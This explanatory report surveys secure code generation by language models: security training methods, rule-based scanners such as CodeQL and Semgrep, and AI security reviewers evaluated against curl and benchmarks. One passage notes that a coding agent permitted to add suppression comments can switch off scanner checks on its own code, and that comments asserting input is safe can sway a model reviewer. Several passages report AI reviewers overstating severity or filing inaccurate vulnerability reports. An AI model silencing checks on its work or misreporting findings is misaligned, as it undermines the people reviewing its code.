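CyberSecEval's detector also looks for bad practices rather than specific vulnerabilities, as Dai and colleagues point out. This matters in one of SecCoderX's examples, where the task was to add a slash to the end of a string in C. The untrained model used copying functions that don't check for space, while the trained model measured the string once and copied exactly that many characters. The trained model's code is better practice, but the untrained model's code had already reserved enough memory, so it could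 overflow only if another part of the program lengthened the string midway.

The researchers also removed parts of the reward one at a time. The effective safety rate fell by 2.6 points without the judge and by 2.3 without the length term. Removing the structure term lowered function by 5.6 points but raised security by 2, and the effective safety rate rose by half a point. So the judge and the length term contribute most to the effective safety rate, while the structure term mainly trades some security for function.

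### Rewarding individual tokens

SecCoderX gives one score to a whole program, even if a single character makes it vulnerable. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a stronger "teacher" model to mark the tokens that make a program secure, such as a length check. They gave each marked token a fixed bonus and, if the teacher found a vulnerability, spread a penalty evenly over the program.

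Quan and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to find and fix vulnerabilities, which raised its joint pass rate on CWEval's C and C++ tasks from 28.9% to 32.7%. Ordinary reinforcement learning then lowered the rate to 30.8%, whereas reinforcement learning with token rewards raised it to 38.5%. Training the same model on SafeCoder's data reduced the rate to 19.2%. The method depends on the teacher model's knowledge of security, and they tested it mainly on C and C++.

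### Teaching a model to think about security first

The earlier reminder experiments suggested that models often know about a vulnerability but don't think of it while coding. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, to think of vulnerabilities while coding.

Researchers took 1,327 ordinary programming tasks in which a vulnerability was possible. For each one, a teacher model, DeepSeek R1, was given detailed instructions to list the CWE types that might apply, draft the code, and revise it to address each type. The researchers then removed the instructions and trained other models to produce the same reasoning and code from the task alone, so that they go through the security steps without being asked.

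One of their examples is a function that writes a welcome message for a web page. The original model, QwQ 32B, put the username straight into the page, which would let an attacker run a script in a visitor's browser. When told to be secure, it removed spaces from the ends of the name, which doesn't help. After training, it identified the risk because the text would appear on a web page, and neutralised the special characters.

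Training raised the share of CWEval tasks on which QwQ 32B wrote secure, working code from 48.2% to 62.2%, the largest gain in any of these studies. The training cost less than $100. The average gain across four models was 9.3 points. The models also improved on weaknesses they had not trained on. After training only on injection flaws, for example, QwQ 32B wrote secure, working code 9.9% more often on memory-safety tasks. This suggests that the model learned to check its code for flaws, not just to apply specific fixes.

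Results are weaker on BaxBench, where the model writes a whole server application. The share of working code that was secure rose by 23%, but the average joint pass rate rose by only 2.3 points. Either the trained models completed fewer tasks or they had little working code to improve. On general programming problems, the effect of training ranged from a 2% gain to a 6.8% loss.

### Is training better than choosing among several answers?

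These studies mostly compare a trained model with the same model untrained. Kadam adds a tougher comparison, which takes four answers from the untrained model, discards any that fail the task's example tests, and keeps the one with the fewest scanner warnings. This method relies on an external check instead of training.

Kadam trained two 2026 models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B, with fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The trained models also got four attempts per task. The table shows their joint pass rates.

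| Method | 31B, CWEval | 31B, BaxBench | 26B, CWEval | 26B, BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one answer | 49.5% | 33.0% | 47.3% | 30.2% |
| No training, best of four | 55.4% | 40.1% | 50.4% | 37.1% |
| Fine-tuning, best of four | 53.7% | 36.7% | 55.8% | 37.6% |
| Preference training, best of four | 54.8% | 39.4% | 56.4% | 35.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four | 56.2% | 38.2% | 53.2% | 38.5% |

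No difference between the trained and untrained models with four attempts exceeds the margin of error. Training reduced scanner warnings further, but this is weak evidence of better security because the training data or rewards were based partly on the scanners' results. A larger comparison on the 31B model gave a similar result. Of 29 published security techniques, some of which involve training, 23 produced fewer detector warnings than choosing among several answers. But only 6 had a higher joint pass rate on CWEval, and most such differences were small enough to be noise.

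A team with a scanner, some tests and a model it can't retrain could therefore get much of the benefit of training by generating four answers and choosing among them. Training still has an advantage because it is done once, while generating four answers takes four times as much compute on every task.

### Larger models

Outside researchers can't retrain models like Claude or GPT with these methods because they don't have the weights. The studies don't describe how Anthropic, OpenAI or Google train their models to write secure code. Claude Fable 5.1's improvement over Fable 5 could come from security training, better general ability, or both, and benchmark scores can't show which.

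Models that are better at programming in general also tend to write more secure code. Across 13 current models, Kadam found a correlation of 0.97 between scores on new programming-contest problems and joint pass rates on BaxBench, which count only code that both works and is secure. Part of this correlation is automatic, because broken code fails the joint test even if it is secure, but stronger models also had fewer security warnings per line. The Last Secure Code Benchmark showed a much weaker link, probably because it compared six strong models whose functional scores were mostly very close.

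For the small models, switching to a larger model helped more than security training. Wu, Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, with no security training, had an effective safety rate of 41.8%, against 35.8% for the 7B version trained with SecCoderX. GPT-4.1 reached 55.0%. Nobody has shown whether the training methods would help frontier models less, because those models already avoid many of the simple flaws, or more, because they have more unused knowledge to draw on.

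### The case for training and its limits

Unlike any external check, training affects all the code a model writes, including code in projects whose owners have never installed a scanner. It can also reduce functionality less than a security instruction does. Wang and colleagues found that a security prompt lowered the general programming score of OpenAI's o3 by 6.2%, although GPT-5.6-Sol lost only 1.5 points in the more recent reminder runs.

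A trained model can also use context as it writes, as QwQ 32B did with the web page. A scanner with a suitable rule might catch the same flaw, but only after the model has written it, and someone then has to fix it.

The main limit of training is that it can't guarantee secure code. Even after the most successful training here, QwQ 32B's code didn't work, wasn't secure, or both, on 38% of CWEval tasks and 78% of BaxBench tasks. A team can't inspect the weights to confirm that the model will never build a shell command from a stored path, but a gate can block every change that matches a rule. Good behaviour on ordinary tasks also doesn't show how a model will respond to a hostile prompt.

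The training tasks are also much simpler than an agent's work. Most are single functions or short programs, with no large project to read. When nearby code lacks a security check, agents leave it out too, and none of these studies tested whether security training prevents this. Sun and colleagues suggest training agents inside vulnerable projects, which would address this problem directly.

Unstated policies are even harder to train for. These methods train models on catalogued weaknesses, 24 types in SecCoderX and 78 in SecPI. An agent trained to go through such a list might have noticed that syft was publishing a password, because exposing sensitive information is a catalogued weakness. But no catalogue lists the directories LocalAI should let a stranger read. Training could give a model a stricter default, such as refusing access to all local files unless the specification allows it, but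 that would break projects whose users need those files.

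## What do rule-based scanners catch and miss?

Rule-based scanners are best at finding flaws that look much the same in every program, such as a visitor's input reaching a database query. They still miss many of these, and they find very few missing permission checks. In AI-written code that researchers checked by hand, CodeQL caught about a third of the vulnerable samples, and Semgrep, another widely used scanner, caught about half.

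### How a scanner follows data

A scanner first parses the source code into a structure of calls, variables and conditions. CodeQL stores this structure in a database, GitHub explains, and each rule is a query that searches it. GitHub says version 2.25.2 runs 492 security queries by default, covering 166 CWE types.

The simplest rules match a pattern. For example, one CodeQL rule flags commands that are joined into one string. Such rules are fast because they don't check where the string's contents came from, but for the same reason the CodeQL rule raised false alarms on fixed strings.

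Taint analysis takes the origin of data into account. GitHub's *Customizing library models for Java and Kotlin* describes the sources, sinks, summaries and sanitisers it uses. A source is a place where untrusted data enters the program, such as a network connection, and a sink is an operation that such data could make dangerous, such as running a database query. The scanner marks data from a source as tainted and follows it through the program. For library code that it can't read, it relies on summaries, such as a rule that joining two strings gives a tainted result if either string was tainted. A sanitiser is a step that makes the data safe, such as a check against a list of permitted values. The scanner raises an alarm if it finds a path from a source to a sink with no sanitiser on the way.

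### The mount service and its database

When the mount service runs, a hostile path from an attacker reaches the shell. In the source code, one part stores the path from the web request in the database, and another reads it back and uses it in a command. Nothing in the Java code links the value read to the value stored earlier, so a scanner normally loses track of the path at the database.

A team can restore the second piece by adding the database as a source, as GitHub advises when stored data might be hostile. The scanner also has to recognise the method that reads the data. The mount service's project uses its own mapper classes for this, so the team may have to write a model for them. Summaries must then carry the taint through the code that assembles the command, and the call that starts the process must count as a sink.

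With all this in place, CodeQL should judge the six AI-written versions correctly. GitHub's *Module CommandArguments* defines an argument as safe if it isn't a shell command and isn't in the first position, which names the program to run. The four list versions qualify because they put "mount" first and the stored values after it, while the two shell versions don't. This definition would still let argument injection through, unlike AWS's stricter rule.

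The drawback of this change is that the scanner then treats every value from the database as suspect, even values that only the program writes. A team has to decide which data an attacker could control, since this can't be determined from the code alone.

The same decision affected the detection of Log4Shell, a 2021 vulnerability in the Java logging library Log4j. CodeQL already modeled the dangerous operation, according to GitHub's *Announcing CodeQL Community Packs*. But untrusted data reaches a logging library through the applications that use it, so by default CodeQL needed the source code of both the library and a web application to trace the whole path. GitHub now offers an optional pack that treats the inputs to a library's public methods as untrusted.

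### Why false alarms are unavoidable

No scanner can catch every vulnerability in every program without ever raising a false alarm. Suppose a program runs a long calculation and, if the calculation finishes, passes a visitor's input to a shell. The program is vulnerable only if the calculation finishes. A scanner that was always right about such programs could therefore tell whether any calculation finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. A scanner can still avoid all misses by flagging every program it can't classify, or avoid all false alarms by flagging none of those programs.

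Most scanners err on the side of flagging code. *QASecClaw* (2026) explains that flagging any input that appears to reach a dangerous operation helps avoid misses but produces many false positives.

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) measured the trade-off on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java web programs written to test scanners. About half of the programs contain a vulnerability.

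| Scanner | Vulnerable programs flagged | Safe programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 97.0% | 68.2% |
| SonarQube | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| Semgrep | 90.4% | 74.8% |
| Joern | 8.2% | 7.2% |

Joern probably raised no alarms because it has few default rules for Java. SonarQube flagged nearly every program, so its alarms are almost useless for identifying the vulnerable ones.

Most of these errors come from shortcuts that keep scanners fast, and have little to do with Turing's limit. For example, one safe program stores a visitor's input in a table under one key and a fixed, harmless value under another, then uses the harmless value in a command. CodeQL and Semgrep both flagged it because they track whether untrusted data entered the table but not which key it was stored under. A person reading the code would easily see that the input never reaches the command.

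### Missing permission checks

Taint analysis looks for paths that carry dangerous data to a dangerous operation, so it can't detect a missing permission check, which creates no such path. MITRE's *CWE-862* gives the example of a bulletin board program that displays private messages. The program checks that the user has logged in and that the message number is valid, but not that the message was addressed to that user. Anyone with an account can therefore read everyone's private messages, even though each line of code works correctly.

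*Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) explains the difficulty in terms of data. To find an injection flaw, a scanner must determine whether a value came from outside, while finding a permission flaw requires determining whose value it is.

A rule could flag every function that lacks a permission check, but many functions are public on purpose, and MITRE warns that such a rule may raise false alarms. MITRE rates automated static analysis as having limited effectiveness against missing permission checks. CodeQL and Semgrep have some rules for permissions, but *ABSENTIA* (2026) reports that these rules test only for the standard guards of particular web frameworks. The two scanners found none of 30 publicly disclosed access-control flaws from 25 projects.

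The method in *ABSENTIA* found 19 of the 30. For each web address the program answers, it infers the permission rule the application seems meant to enforce, then looks for a way to break that rule. About half of its reports were correct. So source code often contains clues to the intended policy that a fixed pattern can't pick up.

### Accuracy on AI-written code

Few evaluations compare scanners with a reliable answer key. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static analysers, found only 43 papers that measured precision (the share of alarms that are right) and 39 that measured recall (the share of vulnerabilities the tool catches).

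*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) provides the best human labels for testing scanners on AI-written code. GPT-4o wrote 1,080 Python samples for 108 tasks, each designed to provoke one type of weakness, and criticised and revised its own drafts. One reviewer then checked every sample for that weakness, and a second checked a tenth of them and almost always agreed. They judged 61% of the samples secure.

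CodeQL passed 80% of the samples and Semgrep passed 60%. Semgrep often flagged the wrong samples, even though its total looks almost exactly right. The counts in this table are approximations calculated from the published percentages.

| | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable samples caught | 145 | 225 |
| Vulnerable samples missed | 276 | 196 |
| False alarms | 71 | 207 |
| Recall | 34% | 54% |
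| Precision | 67% | 52% |
| Reported agreement with the reviewers | 61% | 65% |

The agreement figures are of limited use, because a scanner that never raised an alarm would also have agreed with the reviewers on 61% of the samples. They also don't quite match the other results, which imply agreement of about 68% for CodeQL and 63% for Semgrep. Recall and precision are more informative, and show that CodeQL raises fewer false alarms while Semgrep catches more vulnerabilities.

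Running CodeQL alongside Semgrep helped only a little, because Semgrep had already found most of what CodeQL found. Together they caught about 58% of the vulnerable samples. When both flagged a sample, it was vulnerable 76% of the time, but both flagged only 30% of the vulnerable samples.

CodeQL's recall here is far below its 97% on the OWASP Benchmark. The OWASP programs are standard web code with flaws inserted by hand, which suits fixed rules. GPT-4o's mistakes were sometimes subtler. In one sample, a check was meant to keep redirects within a single website, but neither scanner flagged that an attacker could bypass it and send users elsewhere.

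The study covers one older model and short Python programs. The reviewers looked only for the weakness that each task targeted, so some samples they called secure may have other flaws. Still, the low recall casts doubt on research that relies on scanners to evaluate code. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine studies of secure code generation. Eight used static analysis tools to evaluate the code, and four of those eight involved no manual inspection.

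### Whole projects

In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran CodeQL, Semgrep and Meta's analyser Infer on 20,000 versions of C and C++ code from 1,116 projects. Half the versions contained a known vulnerability and half contained the fix. If the scanners were detecting these vulnerabilities, they should have raised more alarms on the vulnerable versions, but they barely did. Given one vulnerable and one fixed version at random, the number of alarms correctly identified the vulnerable one between 49.5% and 52.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

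This doesn't prove that the scanners found nothing. The researchers counted every alarm in the files that the fix changed, and unrelated alarms appear both before and after a fix, which hides any real detections. Published vulnerabilities are also the ones that got past whatever checks a project already had. But the locations of the alarms also suggest that the scanners detected few of the vulnerabilities. In the cases that Tang and colleagues examined closely, chosen because scores had fallen sharply between years, only 6 of 39 CodeQL alarms and 2 of 620 Infer alarms were on a line that the fix changed.

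In HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, CodeQL warned about a possible overflow in a file with a known vulnerability, which would count as a success under the study's scoring. But the warning remained after the fix, because the actual vulnerability was that HAProxy accepted an empty length header.

False alarms are a bigger burden on whole projects than on short samples. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) ran CodeQL on 167 vulnerable versions of Java projects. Its ten noisiest rules produced 19,456 false alarms and only 8 results that matched the known vulnerabilities. *Memoir* (2026) reports only 865 alarms on 120 projects from the same collection, probably because it used a different set of rules, but about 96% of those alarms were also false.

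A few rules often produce most of the noise. One rule about user input in log files accounted for 60% of the false alarms that Sajadi and colleagues counted. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, two Semgrep rules produced 46% of the alarms attributed to agents' changes. The total number of alarms depends heavily on which rules are switched on, so it is a poor measure of how insecure a project is.

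Sajadi and colleagues also read 500 of the false alarms to find their causes. In 37% of cases, the code already had a check or restriction that CodeQL didn't recognise. Another 29% were in harmless settings, such as test code, and 28% involved data that an attacker couldn't realistically control. The mount service's database also raised the problem of judging which data an attacker can control, but there the result was a missed vulnerability.

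Scanners can also miss vulnerabilities when they check each change separately. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (2026) collects 15 Python vulnerabilities that developers introduced over several commits, each of which looked harmless alone. Semgrep and Bandit, a Python scanner, caught 2 of the 15 when they checked one commit at a time. In one of those two cases, the scan flagged a minor problem with a hard-coded key but missed more than 200 unprotected web endpoints.

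### Combining rules with a language model

In the most common hybrid, a scanner flags possible vulnerabilities and a language model filters out the false positives. Xiong and Zhang used agents that could look through the code to do the filtering. On the OWASP Benchmark, 98.3% of the safe programs were flagged by at least one of four scanners. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, cut this to 6.3%.

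Real projects were harder. The researchers took 50 CodeQL alarms from open-source Java projects and judged 31 of them false and 19 real. These are the results for three models, all run in the OpenHands agent framework, though the GPT-5 row covers only 48 alarms.

| Model | False alarms removed | Real vulnerabilities dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
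| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

GPT-5 removed the most false alarms but discarded two-thirds of the real vulnerabilities. A filter's success at removing false alarms therefore means little without knowing how many real vulnerabilities it discards. The sample is small, and newer models may do better than these three, which all date from 2025. In a separate test on 50 alarms from C and C++ projects, Claude Sonnet 4, running in a different framework called SWE-agent, removed 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed only 1 of 28 real ones.

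A filter can't recover what the scanner missed. On the GPT-4o samples, even a perfect filter behind both scanners would have let about 42% of the vulnerable code through. Other hybrids use the model to improve the search. CodeQL's official rules found 24 (38.7%) of the known vulnerabilities in *QLPro*'s (2025) test set, while a system that combined CodeQL with Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 41. The paper attributes many of the misses to the official rules' overly general definitions of sources and sinks.

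A model can also rewrite the rules so that a false alarm doesn't come back. Sajadi and colleagues first wrote their own refinements, which removed 82% of the 500 alarms they had studied but only 16% of all results from the ten rules, because many causes were specific to one project. They then asked two coding agents to adapt the refinements to new projects. The agents succeeded on 56% and 62% of tasks, compared with 28% without the refinements. Unlike a filter, the new rule can be inspected by people and runs on every later scan without another call to the model.

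### Leaked secrets and risky packages

Secret scanners search code for passwords and access keys, usually by matching known key formats. They would not have caught the syft leak, because the user supplies that password when the program runs and it never appears in the source. Dependency checkers compare a project's outside packages with lists of known vulnerabilities. One of them, Trivy, reported 56,580 possible vulnerabilities in the 1,388 sets of research code examined in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), and rated nearly half of them high or critical. Many may be harmless, since a project might never use the vulnerable part of a package. Coding agents add another risk, because a model can invent a package name. If an attacker registers that name, anyone who installs the package runs the attacker's code. A list of known vulnerabilities doesn't cover a new package, so a team also needs to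 check that each package is the one it intended to use.

### The advantages of fixed rules

A scanner normally gives the same verdict on the same code if its version and settings haven't changed, and each alarm points to a specific rule and line. Veracode's *Managing LLM Code Security at Scale with Hybrid SAST* argues that this makes scanners suitable for enforcing policies and satisfying auditors. Veracode has a commercial interest in that argument, but it is sound, because if a scanner blocks a change, the developer can see why and reproduce the result. Veracode's claim that language models are bad at finding common flaws is weaker, because it relies on how often models write those flaws, not how often they overlook them in review.

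A new version of a rule-based scanner can miss vulnerabilities that an earlier version detected. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier test of 114 CodeQL versions on 3,993 public vulnerabilities, in which this happened with 21 vulnerabilities. A scan can also fail without anyone noticing. In their own study, 79% of the Semgrep runs had parsing problems or timeouts, yet every run reported success.

Scanners don't need a language model, so they usually take little enough compute to run on every change. Some checks are much slower, though. For example, two CodeQL queries could use up a 12-hour time limit by themselves.

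Scanners are also hard to mislead with comments. Taint analysis follows what the code does, so a comment claiming that an input is safe doesn't affect the result, whereas it can influence a language model, which reads the comment along with the code. However, many scanners let developers suppress an alarm by adding a special comment. Developers use these comments to silence false positives, but an agent allowed to add them can turn off the check on its own code.

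## Do AI reviewers find what the rules miss?

AI reviewers find many flaws that rule-based scanners miss, even in code that people have scanned for years. Some of the best evidence comes from curl, a tool and library for internet transfers with more than twenty billion installations. Its maintainers constantly run static analysers and have long used fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of unexpected input to make it fail. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, credits AI tools with another 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg is curl's lead developer and does not sell a scanner. But AI reviewers are much worse at judging whether a flaw matters for security, and they can give different results on the same code.

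### How the products work

Anthropic released Claude Code Security in February 2026 and has since renamed it Claude Security. OpenAI followed in March with Codex Security. Both read the repository's code without depending on a list of known patterns.

According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, Codex Security copies the repository into an isolated container and writes a threat model, which summarises what the system does, where outside input enters, which parts trust each other, and what the code assumes about logins. It then searches the code and its past changes for likely flaws. It tries to reproduce each one by running commands or tests in the container, and keeps the output as evidence. It marks the flaws it reproduces as validated and keeps the rest on the list as unvalidated. It may also propose a small patch, which a person has to review and submit. A first scan can take several hours, or days for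 a large repository.

Teams can edit the threat model to record policies that the code doesn't reveal, though someone has to think of each policy first. For the mount service, they could note that users control the stored paths. For LocalAI, they could write that strangers may read files only in the models directory.

Claude Security also traces data through the program and looks at how its parts interact. Anthropic says Claude then re-examines each finding and tries to prove or disprove it. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), each finding comes with a CWE category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix that a person must approve. Since August 2026, the scans can run on Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic otherwise restricts because it is so good at hacking.

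According to VentureBeat, the products differ mainly in how they check their findings, with Claude reviewing its own results and Codex Security testing them in a sandbox. A second review can repeat the first one's mistake, whereas a working attack is strong evidence that the flaw is real. A failed attack is weaker evidence that the flaw is not real, because the sandbox may lack something the program needs to run.

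Neither method shows how an organisation has set up its live system. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, a paper from the US think tank CSIS, points out that many security failures come from configuration, login processes and infrastructure, which a tool that analyses source code can't observe.

### Checks that exist but don't work

OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) argues that the hardest vulnerabilities usually involve a check that is present in the code but doesn't guarantee what the rest of the system relies on. In its example, a web application receives an address, compares it with a list of permitted patterns, decodes any special characters, and redirects the visitor to the result. A scanner can follow the address through these steps and detect the check. But because the check comes before the decoding, the visitor may end up at a different address from the one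 that passed. The web framework Express had a real vulnerability of this sort in 2024.

CodeQL and Semgrep both missed a similar flaw in one of the GPT-4o samples that Firouzi and Ghafari checked. Scanners also make the opposite mistake, flagging code whose check works. In both cases, the scanner can't determine whether the check works.

Codex Security tests a check by trying to break it. It can extract the few lines that handle one input and run them on many generated values. For complicated conditions, such as whether a number can grow too large for its storage, it can use a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of equations and inequalities.

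Stenberg lists other advantages that AI tools have over older analysers when reviewing curl. They can compare comments with what the code does, and use information about the internet protocols that curl is supposed to follow and how outside libraries behave. They can also review code for platforms on which the project can't run its other analysers. The tools find new instances of familiar mistakes, but he has not seen one report a new kind of vulnerability.

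### Should the reviewer start from a scanner's report?

OpenAI chose not to build Codex Security as a filter for a scanner's findings, for three reasons. A list of findings may draw the model towards code the scanner has already searched. The findings also carry assumptions, such as which checks are adequate, and may lead the model to confirm or dismiss them without investigating further. And if the model starts with another tool's results, OpenAI can't easily measure what the model found by itself.

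The third reason matters more to OpenAI than to its customers, who mainly want someone to find the flaw. The first two are plausible, but OpenAI supports them with reasoning, not an experiment. Earlier results are mixed. GPT-5 dismissed most of the real vulnerabilities when it filtered CodeQL's alarms, which fits OpenAI's concern about having a model confirm or dismiss findings. But the system in *QLPro*, which used a language model to help with the search as well as judge the results, found more than CodeQL's official rules did.

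OpenAI's argument also covers only where the model should start. A team can avoid the first two problems by running a scanner and an AI reviewer separately and combining their findings. OpenAI recommends rule-based scanners for enforcing coding standards and catching simple flaws at scale, and says Codex Security complements them.

Companies that sell rule-based scanners argue for combining rules with AI more closely. Checkmarx has built a scanner that applies fixed rules, uses a language model to cover more programming languages, and then filters out false alarms. Snyk recommends using AI to find flaws and fixed, repeatable checks to decide which results to trust. Similarly, Ronen Slavin, chief technology officer of the security company Cycode, wrote that security teams need consistent results that an auditor can reproduce, according to VentureBeat.

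These companies could lose a lot of business to AI reviewers. CSIS names Checkmarx and Snyk among the firms whose core business Claude Code Security could severely affect. On the day Claude Code Security was released, shares in JFrog, which sells tools for securing the software supply chain, fell by nearly 25%, though CSIS considers the wider fall in security shares an overreaction. OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite interest, since they sell AI reviewers as well as the coding agents whose output needs reviewing.

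Evidence supports the concern about consistency, some of it from another interested company. In 2025, Semgrep, which makes the scanner of the same name, tested two coding agents as bug finders. *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* reports that repeated runs of the same prompt on the same code often gave very different results. Claude Code did best on flaws that let users open other people's records, but only 13 of its 59 reports of them were correct. Only 2 of its 38 reports of SQL injection, where an attacker's input changes a database query, were correct. So the agent was weakest on a kind of flaw that suits taint analysis and did somewhat better on one that fixed rules rarely catch. These agents are now well out of date, but a recent benchmark shows that newer ones still give inconsistent results.

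### Finding and fixing flaws without a hint

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) tested whether agents can find and repair vulnerabilities that nobody has pointed out. The researchers, at Collinear AI, planted new flaws in real open-source projects to create 250 tasks covering 185 CWE types and eight programming languages. Each agent received the repository and a description of its threat model, but not the type of flaw, its location, or the number of places that needed fixing. It had one hour and no internet access. A repair counted only if it blocked the researchers' attacks and the project's functional tests still passed.

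The table shows the five best of the eleven agents, and the worst.

| Model | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in four attempts | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |
| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 |

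Claude Opus 5.5 solved 132 tasks on all four attempts and another 66 on only some of them, so a single run could have succeeded or failed on about a quarter of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, solving 138 tasks every time and 44 sometimes. Repeated runs therefore help, and at four cents an attempt they can be very cheap. But the second column of results overstates what a team would get in ordinary use, because without the researchers' hidden tests, the team wouldn't know which of the four repairs had worked.

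Different models also solved different tasks. The top three together solved 226 of the 250, compared with 198 for Claude Opus 5.5 alone.

Agents did worst on weaknesses in trust boundaries and request handling, such as server-side request forgery and unsafe redirects, where the best agents solved 58.3% of attempts. When Wu and colleagues asked agents to write code, the joint pass rate for request forgery was far lower, at 2.4%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the CWE-bench models are mostly newer and the group of weaknesses is broader. The CWE-bench agents also knew they were looking for flaws and had a threat model, which may have contained the kind of policy that a coding task leaves unstated.

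CWE-bench doesn't measure false alarms. Every repository contained a planted flaw, so an agent that assumed every repository was flawed would have been right. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also didn't run CodeQL or Semgrep on the tasks, so the scores can't show how many of these flaws the rules would have missed. And planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than those developers introduce by accident.

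### What the companies' own figures show

In the last 30 days before its launch, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) in outside repositories. OpenAI reports 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, or about one serious finding per hundred commits. The low rate of critical findings could mean that the tool produces little noise, as OpenAI suggests, or that it misses most critical flaws. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the findings were real. The 14 CVE identifiers assigned to flaws that OpenAI had reported to open-source projects are better evidence that the tool finds real flaws.

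OpenAI also reports that false positive rates fell by more than 50% during the trial period. It gives no starting figure, so they could have fallen from 80% to below 40%, or from 10% to below 5%.

Claude did much worse in a test published by Checkmarx, which asked it to search one production codebase for vulnerabilities using a single prompt and no further context. Claude reported eight, and only two were real. Even if the codebase were typical, eight findings are so few that the true share of correct findings could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. VentureBeat noted in March that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had submitted its claims to an independent audit.

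### Real bugs, doubtful vulnerabilities

Anthropic has since published more detailed figures. In April 2026, it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

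Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and pays outside security firms to check some of the results. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November, covering Mythos and other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

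The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. But they reviewed only a sixth of the total, and "valid" includes flaws someone had already reported and flaws the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review. It considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

Most of the flaws with public CVE records are memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Fuzzers and older analysers look for those too, so the large totals are weak evidence of how well Claude finds missing permission checks. The records do include a few permission flaws, such as one that let users of the workflow system Temporal tamper with other users' workflows. Another, in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, let lines in a connection file act as command-line options. This resembles the argument injection in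 the mount service that CodeQL's definition of a safe argument would let through.

In May 2026, Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. curl's security team reviewed them for several hours and accepted one, which it rated low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and the fourth was a bug but not a vulnerability.

A larger batch came in November from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Another 3 were not bugs. The fix suggested in the last report would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

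By curl's standard, then, only 11% of the claims were correct, far below Anthropic's 94.2%, but 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified a real problem. Both sets of figures are consistent with a reviewer that usually finds a real problem but often misjudges whether an attacker could use it. The outside firms' figures on severity also support this. By May, they and Anthropic had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical, and agreed with that rating for only 62.4%. curl has also become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, which partly explains its low figure. Stenberg complains that many recent reports from AI tools involve combinations of options that no real user would choose.

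A clean result from an AI reviewer doesn't mean the code is clean either. The May Mythos report covered curl's HTTP/2 code and found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. In October, curl fixed one in HTTP/2 uploads that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on the user's machine. It was only the third high-severity flaw curl had published since 2021, and Anthropic's own OSS Scanner found it. Unless someone introduced the flaw after May, the first scan missed it. Other researchers also kept finding vulnerabilities after the May report. AISLE, which sells an AI security tool, counts 18 in one later release of curl, a record for the project, and claims credit for 6.

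When OpenAI launched Codex Security in March, maintainers told the company that they were receiving too many low-quality reports. Stenberg writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, and that the problem now is the number of accurate ones. Nearly all are far too long, but many include a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to produce. The workload was so heavy that curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, as Stenberg recounts in *What the bliss taught us* (2026).

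### A different kind of external scanner

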